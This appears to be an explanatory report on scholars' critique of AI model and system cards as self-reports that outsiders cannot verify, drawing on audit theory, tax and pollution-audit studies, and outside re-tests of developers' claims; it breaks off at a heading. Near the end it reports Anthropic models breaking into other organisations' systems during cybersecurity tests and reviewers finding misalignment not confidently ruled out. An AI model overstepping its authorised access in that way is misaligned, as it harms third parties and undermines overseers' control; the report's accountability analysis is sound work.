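# Algorithmic audit scholars' critique of model cards as unverified self-reporting

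## What model cards are and who criticises them

A model card is a document in which the developer of a machine-learning model reports the model's purpose, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages. The leading AI companies now publish system cards, which developed from model cards but are much longer and cover a model together with its safeguards and safety tests.

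Both documents are self-reports, written by the party that built the product. Scholars of algorithmic auditing, the practice of testing automated systems against stated expectations, have explained most fully why that matters. They argue that a company's description of its own product cannot hold the company to account unless someone independent can check it. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the foremost of these scholars and one of the nine people who wrote the model cards paper.

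### The original card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards because developers were releasing models for use in medicine, hiring and policing with very little information about how well they worked, or for whom. Systematic errors came to light only after the models were in use and had harmed people. The paper gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, who found as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Electronic components come with datasheets that give their performance under different test conditions, but machine learning models had nothing comparable.

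The proposed card has nine sections. The paper includes an example card for a small model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer should report | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; 2018; version 1; a convolutional neural network |
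| Intended use | Purposes and users in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could change performance | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting; tests cover only gender and age |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds and uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
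| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise the basic distribution of groups | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates across gender and age groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | The photographs show public figures; the authors inferred nothing new about them |
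| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, including untested groups | No coverage of race or skin type; gender only as male or female |

Quantitative analyses are central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues wanted disaggregated results, meaning results for each group or condition, and for combinations of groups, instead of a single average. They illustrate why with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. Separate tables of hiring by sex and by race would have looked acceptable, because neither would have shown that the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

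For the smile detector, the authors report four error rates. Let TP and FP stand for the faces that the model rightly and wrongly labels as smiling, and TN and FN for those it rightly and wrongly labels as not smiling. Then:

- the false positive rate, FP/(FP+TN), is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling;
- the false negative rate, FN/(FN+TP), is the share of real smiles that it misses;
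- the false discovery rate, FP/(FP+TP), is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
- the false omission rate, FN/(FN+TN), is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

Different error rates matter to different people, and making each rate equal across groups satisfies a different mathematical definition of fairness. Equal false negative rates, for instance, satisfy what computer scientists call equality of opportunity. The smile detector's error rates varied between groups. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. Men overall had a higher false negative rate. The authors concluded that the model might suit an application that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection, that it might be a poor choice for a diverse audience, and that further training on pictures of older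 men could help.

The authors list race and Fitzpatrick skin type, a dermatological scale of skin tone, among the factors likely to affect a system of this kind. They did not test for either, because no public dataset of smiling faces carried the labels. They state this omission under caveats and note that earlier work had found disproportionate errors linked to skin type. A reader of the card therefore learns that skin type may affect the model's error rate, but not by how much. Measuring the effect would require running the model on a new set of labelled photographs.

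The paper's second example, a card for a system that scores online comments for toxicity, shows how much can change between versions. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which some users had already noticed, and the fifth did considerably better. The system's training data was proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues say developers need not reveal private information or training techniques, but should give at least basic details of the training data when they cannot describe it in full. They are stricter about test data, saying that evaluation datasets should be available to third parties so that a card's figures are "statistically accurate and verifiable". Outsiders could then test a developer's claims, but nothing in the format obliges developers to follow this advice.

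### From model cards to system cards

The documents have since grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in the card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, from June 2024. A year later, a card covering Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models had 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had more than 200. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, has 319 pages by the count in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. In September, the forum's review of the next release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, described a document of more than 200 pages as "as per usual". It called the document a "model card", a name many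 writers use interchangeably with "system card". Some cards are still compact. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the sections on disallowed content, mental health and attempts to bypass the safeguards all begin within the first six pages.

The subject matter has also changed. The Fable 5 card has long chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the model's conduct when it acts on its own, and the model's welfare. It gives much less space to breaking down results by social group, which was the centre of the 2018 proposal. The main benchmark for social bias takes up about two of the 319 pages, and tests in different languages about three more.

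System cards also include some work by outsiders, which the original format did not require. The Fable 5 card has sections on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Andon Labs, and it cites the conclusions of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic still writes the card and decides what to correct. On June 25 it changed the summary's rating of alignment risk, the danger that the model acts against its makers' intentions, from "low" to "very low" to match a later chapter. The same day it corrected its description of a test called BenchCAD. The card had reported a grading change that Anthropic had not applied to the runs behind the published scores. An outsider could hardly have caught that mistake, because it concerned Anthropic's internal version of the test.

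*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes system cards as an important mechanism for transparency and public accountability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens more modestly, as a report of "the work we did" to understand and reduce the model's risks. The criticism of cards depends on distinguishing transparency from accountability.

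### Accountability and the three kinds of audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, define accountability as the state of being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts. They add that an algorithm cannot be accountable, because it is not a moral or legal agent, but the organisation that builds it can. The critics need a fuller definition, in which a company is accountable when it has to answer for a system and its effects to someone who can check the answer and act on it. A company can publish a frank and detailed model card without meeting that condition.

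Audits are the usual way of doing the checking. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison between how a product really behaves and clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. The company whose system the auditor examines is the auditee, and the conventional classification of audits turns on the auditor's relationship to it. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, give the version that is easiest to apply:

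- A first-party audit, or internal audit, is the work of the company's own staff. Microsoft, Google and Twitter all had teams for this by 2022.
- A second-party audit is the work of a contractor whom the company hires. The consultancy ORCAA, for example, audited the job-screening software of a company called HireVue.
- A third-party audit is the work of someone with no contract with the company. The journalists of ProPublica carried out a famous one when they analysed a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. They found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants.

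*Outsider Oversight* came out in the same year as *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and Raji is an author of both, but the papers use different definitions. *Outsider Oversight* defines a third-party auditor as an "ostensibly independent" party engaged specifically to do the audit. Its example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit organisation that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the effect on human rights of the company's entry into Myanmar. Under the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, that was a second-party audit because Facebook engaged the auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats investigations by journalists and academics as the model of a third-party audit, whereas *Outsider Oversight* says they "are not conventionally considered audits". *Outsider Oversight* also defines "second-party" differently, using it to cover checks by a contractual counterparty, such as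 a public agency that tests a facial recognition product it is buying.

Raji and colleagues (2022) recognise this confusion and add a separate distinction between internal oversight, by people whom the auditee employs or contracts, and external oversight, by people with no such ties. Their "external" is close to what Costanza-Chock and her co-authors mean by "third-party". From here on, this report uses "third-party" in the stricter sense, which requires that the auditor have no contract with the auditee. Under the looser definition, a company could hire its own auditor and truthfully advertise a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, likewise classes audits by the big consulting firms that developers hire as second-party.

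### The critics

Most of the argument appears in three papers. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, set out a procedure for a company's staff to audit a system before launch, and they acknowledge the limits of auditing one's own employer. *Outsider Oversight*, which Raji wrote with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, draws on audits in fields such as finance and medicine to examine how outsiders could oversee AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, reports a survey of 152 people in and around AI auditing and ten interviews. Asked for "best in class" auditors, six respondents named Buolamwini, Raji and Timnit Gebru, which is some evidence of their standing, although two of the three ran the survey.

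The critique of model cards began with the people who proposed them, and these critics do not oppose the cards themselves. Raji and Gebru co-wrote the 2018 proposal, and five of its nine authors also co-wrote the 2020 paper about internal audits. In the proposal's closing discussion, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore called the card one tool among many and named others to go with it, including third-party auditing, adversarial testing and better channels for user feedback.

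The two 2022 papers do not discuss model cards by name in their main texts or printed appendices. Raji and colleagues (2022) criticise internal audits, which are "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled" by the companies being audited. Costanza-Chock and colleagues worry about unverifiable claims to have passed an audit. *Outsider Oversight* comes closest to discussing cards when it criticises lawmakers who specify what a company's assessment must contain, including the documentation, and so assume that the company will carry it out.

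The case against model cards applies this reasoning to a document that the 2022 papers leave out. If an audit by a company's own staff is not enough, a description the company writes without an auditor is unlikely to be better. But a card was never meant to deliver a verdict, so it is not a failed audit. Raji and colleagues (2020) treat model cards as material for an auditor to collect before testing starts, and their worked example reuses the smile-detector card. So it is consistent to think that developers should write cards, as Raji evidently did, and to object when a company or a regulator treats the card as verification.

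## The argument that a self-written card cannot hold its author to account

Applied to model cards, the critics' reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. The developer chooses what to test and what to report.
2. The developer gains from a good report.
3. A reader cannot detect errors or omissions from the card alone.
4. Accountability needs someone other than the developer who can check the card and act on the result.

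If all four premises are true, a card that only its author has checked cannot hold that author to account, even if the author is honest. The third premise matters most, and as worded here it is slightly too strong.

### The developer chooses what to test and report

Suppose a developer tests a face recognition model on 1,000 photographs, 900 of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. The model gets 1% of the first group and 20% of the second wrong, for a total of 29 errors. The developer can truthfully report an overall error rate of 2.9%, even though the rate for darker-skinned people is nearly seven times as high.

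The overall error rate is E = p·d + (1 − p)·l, where p is the share of darker-skinned faces in the test set, and d and l are the error rates for darker and lighter faces. The developer sets p by choosing the photographs. The same model would have an error rate of 10.5% if the test set had equal numbers of each group, and about 1.2% if only ten of the thousand faces were darker-skinned.

Results broken down by skin type would reveal the 20%, but the 2018 format lets the developer choose the groups, measures and datasets. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* admits that its smile detector was not tested for skin type. Another developer could skip the same test and not disclose it. A regulator could remove much of this discretion by prescribing the tests, which would weaken the first premise but not the other three.

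Developers also choose which models to document. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, asked 19 legal experts and civil-society staff to comment on real examples of model cards and similar documents. Interviewees feared that companies publish documents for their well-developed, lower-risk models and hold them back for the models that most need outside scrutiny. One of them, reading Meta's card for the Instagram feed, noticed that it listed only some of the ranking rules and suspected the company of picking "very mundane" ones. The interviewees had no way to test these suspicions. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, and some people they approached refused to join a study funded by a technology company, so the sample may lean towards people sympathetic to the industry.

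### The developer gains from a good report

Good results help sell a model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that competition may tempt developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. But having a motive doesn't prove that any developer has done so. Some of the best measurements of self-reporting come from tax.

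*Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party also reported to the authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. NBER's digest of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, reports that the researchers attributed low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. The pattern is the same in the United States, where the IRS estimates that people misreport 1% of income when someone else both reports it and withholds tax from it, 6% when someone else only reports it, and 55% when there is little or no outside reporting.

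The comparison with tax reporting has limits. A "third party" in tax is typically an employer or a bank, whose contract with the taxpayer would disqualify it as a third-party auditor. The Danish experiment randomised audits but not who reported the income, so some of the gap may reflect differences between wage earners and the self-employed. The studies support the view that self-reports become much less reliable when the person reporting has something to gain and nobody else supplies the same facts, but they do not imply that 37% of the claims in model cards are false.

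A defender of cards can answer that companies have strong reasons to be truthful, because the law can punish false statements and a system card has many more readers than a tax return, some of them hostile. But Danish law forbade lying about either kind of income, and the main difference was how easily the authority could catch a lie. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. A true but selective figure, like the 2.9% above, is also harder to punish than a false one.

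Legal risk can make cards less informative. Interviewees told Kawakami and colleagues that company lawyers discourage disclosure of known risks, because a written record would show that the company knew about them. Even a sincere team that hopes for a good result can settle on a favourable definition without noticing.

### A reader cannot detect errors from the card alone

Suppose two developers publish identical model cards, both reporting error rates of 1% for lighter-skinned faces and 2% for darker-skinned ones. One developer ran the tests, and the other made up the second figure. A reader cannot tell which card is false without something from outside the cards, such as the model, the test data or the developer's records.

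*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) contains a small, innocent example. It says that the faces in CelebA, the photographs behind the smile detector, are 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned. It cites *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), whose table has the figures reversed, with 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The paper then suggests adding pictures of underrepresented groups to the training data, and a reader who trusted the printed figures would add the wrong ones. The model in the earlier example would have an error rate of 3.7% on the real mix and 17.3% on the misprinted one. An alert reader might have doubted that six in seven of these celebrities were dark-skinned, but would have had to open the cited source to confirm the mistake.

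Readers can catch some faults on their own. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Those questions can expose a broad conclusion that rests on a narrow benchmark. Readers can also spot contradictions, such as the two different ratings of alignment risk in Anthropic's Fable 5 card. The premise should therefore be only that a reader cannot detect a false result that fits the rest of the card, or an omission that leaves no trace.

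Model cards also have the advantage of giving outsiders published claims to refute, but only when the developer supplies enough detail and access to test those claims. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how often developers do this.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and asked whether an outsider could validate each one using only what the developer had released with it. Scored on a six-field rubric built for the study, about 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the test itself. The numbers are small, and Chaudhury calls the work a proof of concept.

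In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a three-point scale based on OECD policy. The scale grades how well a claim is supported, which is a less strict test than whether it can be reproduced.

| Claims | Well supported | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 28.1% |

Mahule's sample includes 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on other people's models. The percentages therefore do not describe self-written cards alone. Neither study shows how many claims are false, since a developer can be right about something nobody else can check. Even so, the results weaken the defence that outsiders will refute false claims, because on Chaudhury's rubric outsiders could directly test about one claim in five.

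### Complete is not the same as true

Most transparency scores measure whether a developer has said something on each topic. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built a typical one in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Their software searches for public documentation on a model and passes it to three language models, which vote on whether each of 23 topics is "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total score and critical risks for 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

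A detailed account of a test would earn full marks on this scale even if the test was badly run or the account was made up, so a company could raise its score without making its card more accurate. The score is still useful for finding gaps. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers were especially likely to leave out information about deception, hallucination and child safety.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* has the same limit because it scores companies on what they have publicly disclosed about keeping the promises they made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and the paper concludes that such disclosures should be verifiable.

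### Two figures that outsiders re-ran

Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet served much the same purpose as a model card, and the company reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

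Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Most of the dispute was about definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The researchers used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and they excluded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition.

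Epic objected that the study used a hypothetical set-up and a low threshold for alerts, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold changes how many alerts a hospital gets, but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The variation among outside tests is a better reason for caution. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results for Epic's first model that range from 0.47 to 0.83. The Michigan figure is one more measurement, made by people with different interests and better access to the patients' records.

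In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 language model had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or used a different set of problems, and the released version was not identical to the one OpenAI had announced. Both scores may be correct for the conditions of each test. But most readers of the announcement did not have the problems, so they could not have found the lower score themselves.

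### Someone else must be able to check and act

The Michigan researchers could check Epic's figure, but they could not make Epic or its customers act on what they found. Epic released a new version in 2022 that used an international consensus definition of sepsis. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that work on this version had begun in February 2021, four months before the study came out, so the study may not have prompted the change.

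*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the company's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the company's self-report held up, at least in hospitals that had tuned the model to their own patients. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same study. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025, even though a bad result had already been published.

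Some people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about cards in general. One said "it's not always clear what, then, gets done with that transparency". Several wanted documents that would let outsiders respond to a harm and help reduce it, instead of only reading about it.

Instead of relying on an outside checker, a company could have its own staff test the card's claims and give them the authority to stop a launch. Raji and colleagues (2020) propose a five-stage internal audit of this kind and apply it to two hypothetical projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool that screens for child abuse.

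1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, and they review it against the company's stated principles.
2. **Mapping.** They identify who built each part, interview those people and start a list of possible failures. The smile detector might fail autistic people, for example, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the model card, the documentation of the data and other records, and they can require engineers to write whatever is missing.
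4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on remedies with the engineers. The smile detector might need more varied training data. The company might cancel the child abuse tool altogether.

Because the auditors run their own tests at the fourth stage, the card does not count as proof even inside the company.

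Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of a product before anyone gets hurt, whereas outsiders can often only send inputs to the finished product and study the outputs. But the paper also says that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and it warns that audits could turn into reputation management. It presents internal audits as a complement to external accountability, partly because they generate documents that outside auditors can use.

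An internal audit can make a card more accurate and let managers hold engineers to account. It does much less for the public, who receive another document from the same company. On this argument, public accountability requires a checker who does not answer to the developer. How far an outside auditor meets that condition depends on who pays the auditor and how much the auditor can see.

The argument does not rule out other uses for cards. Raji and colleagues call them "extremely useful for internal development purposes", and Kawakami's interviewees also thought such documents valuable. An engineer who inherits a colleague's model can learn its intended use from the card and run the model if something looks odd. Buyers can use cards to compare products and rule out unsuitable ones, but they take a bigger risk when they rely on the figures. A hospital that chose Epic's first model based on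 its information sheet could have got a much less accurate tool than it expected. Wong, Currey and colleagues confirmed Epic's figure for the second version, but they still advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients.

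## What makes a check independent

An auditor from outside the company may still depend on it for the job, the fee and the evidence. Raji and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, mainly in the United States, to see how they deal with this. The systems differ in five features:

1. Targets and scope: who decides which companies face an audit, and what question the auditor has to answer.
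2. Auditor independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether the auditor must eventually move on to other clients.
3. Access: what the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation.
4. Professional standards: the rules on method, training and accreditation.
5. Action after the audit: whether anyone has to publish the findings or fix the faults.

When a company picks and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up, the audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". The auditor sees only what the company chooses to show and knows that a harsh report could lose it the next contract. The claim is about the combination of these conditions. Some established audit systems let companies choose and pay their auditors, but all such systems in the survey also have a scheme for accrediting auditors.

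### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Accreditation may not be enough to make an auditor independent. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

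The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, less than proper measurements would have cost.
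- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers took the gap between each auditor's readings and the repeat readings, measured it in standard deviations and averaged it across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

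Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the repeat readings 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were fabricating data.

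Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Average pollution at these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest ones.

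Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm does not pay them. The trial alone cannot show this, because the plants got all four changes together, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. They argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay would do little without repeat checks, since a plant could still bribe its auditor, and repeat checks would do less if plants could keep rehiring lenient firms. It is safer to conclude that the package worked, and that certification and the threat of being struck off had failed without it.

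Other studies that Raji and colleagues collect bear on single features:

- An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. That favours rotating auditors, although a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works.
- Food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and more consistent.
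- The accounting firm PwC missed major violations when it monitored suppliers, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.
- Evidence on publishing results is mixed. Food businesses in one study followed the rules better once inspectors' findings became public, but a study of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions found grade inflation and inspectors drawn away from worse hazards.

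### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. The temptation to please a paying client probably exists elsewhere, since researchers have found it in credit ratings, car emissions tests and accounting as well as in pollution. The remedy is harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second laboratory could repeat a reading with the same technology. It also had dozens of audit firms to assign, and a regulator that had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. Nobody has an agreed limit or a standard instrument for a claim such as "alignment risk is low", and few organisations could attempt the measurement. Food inspectors disagreed even with a health code to apply. Random repeat checks would suit narrower claims, such as an error rate or a benchmark score, which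 a second team can retest.

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known outside audit in AI, had almost no institutional support. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by gender and skin type. They then tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the photographs. None of these companies had hired them, and any customer could have bought the same access. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

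Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

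The contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to act, but does not prove it, because there were only two companies to compare them with and no earlier results for either. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, and may have improved more on these photographs than elsewhere.

NIST, the US standards agency, had been testing face recognition for years with much better access. Yet Raji and colleagues point out that its regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until after *Gender Shades*. It then found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Scope belongs on the list because a tester with good access can still fail to measure something important.

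*Gender Shades* was possible because the products that it tested were on sale. Outsiders cannot see a company's training data or its internal monitoring, and even those who study public products face legal risks. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Raji's plan to address these barriers with a national incident reporting system, an oversight board to certify auditors, and a legal right of access that a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission would arrange for those auditors.

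### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, has a narrow scope and lets employers decide most other features of the audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6, but the law doesn't set a ratio at which a tool fails.

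The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build or use the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. They still allow the employer or vendor to choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Raji and colleagues had complained in 2022 that the city's proposal did not make clear how auditors would be selected or vetted.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance,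 while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The agency relied largely on complaints. Complaints help an agency choose whom to investigate when the people affected can see the harm, as nursing home residents often can, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision. Most employers published nothing and the city hardly checked, so the law was already weak before the quality of any audit could matter.

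### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has much more expertise and access than auditors of hiring software usually have, but only because the company under review agrees to give it that access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

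The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work. But a veto makes published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because the public might never hear of reviews that companies blocked. The review also wasn't a third-party audit in the strict sense, because METR worked on terms agreed with Anthropic.

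The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

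Here too, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public account. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. The private report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

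Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose mistakes. In July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

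*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Those ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic in public. METR (2026) had already found in May that the company's case for very low risk from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot make Anthropic change a safeguard or delay a model, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

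### Three state laws

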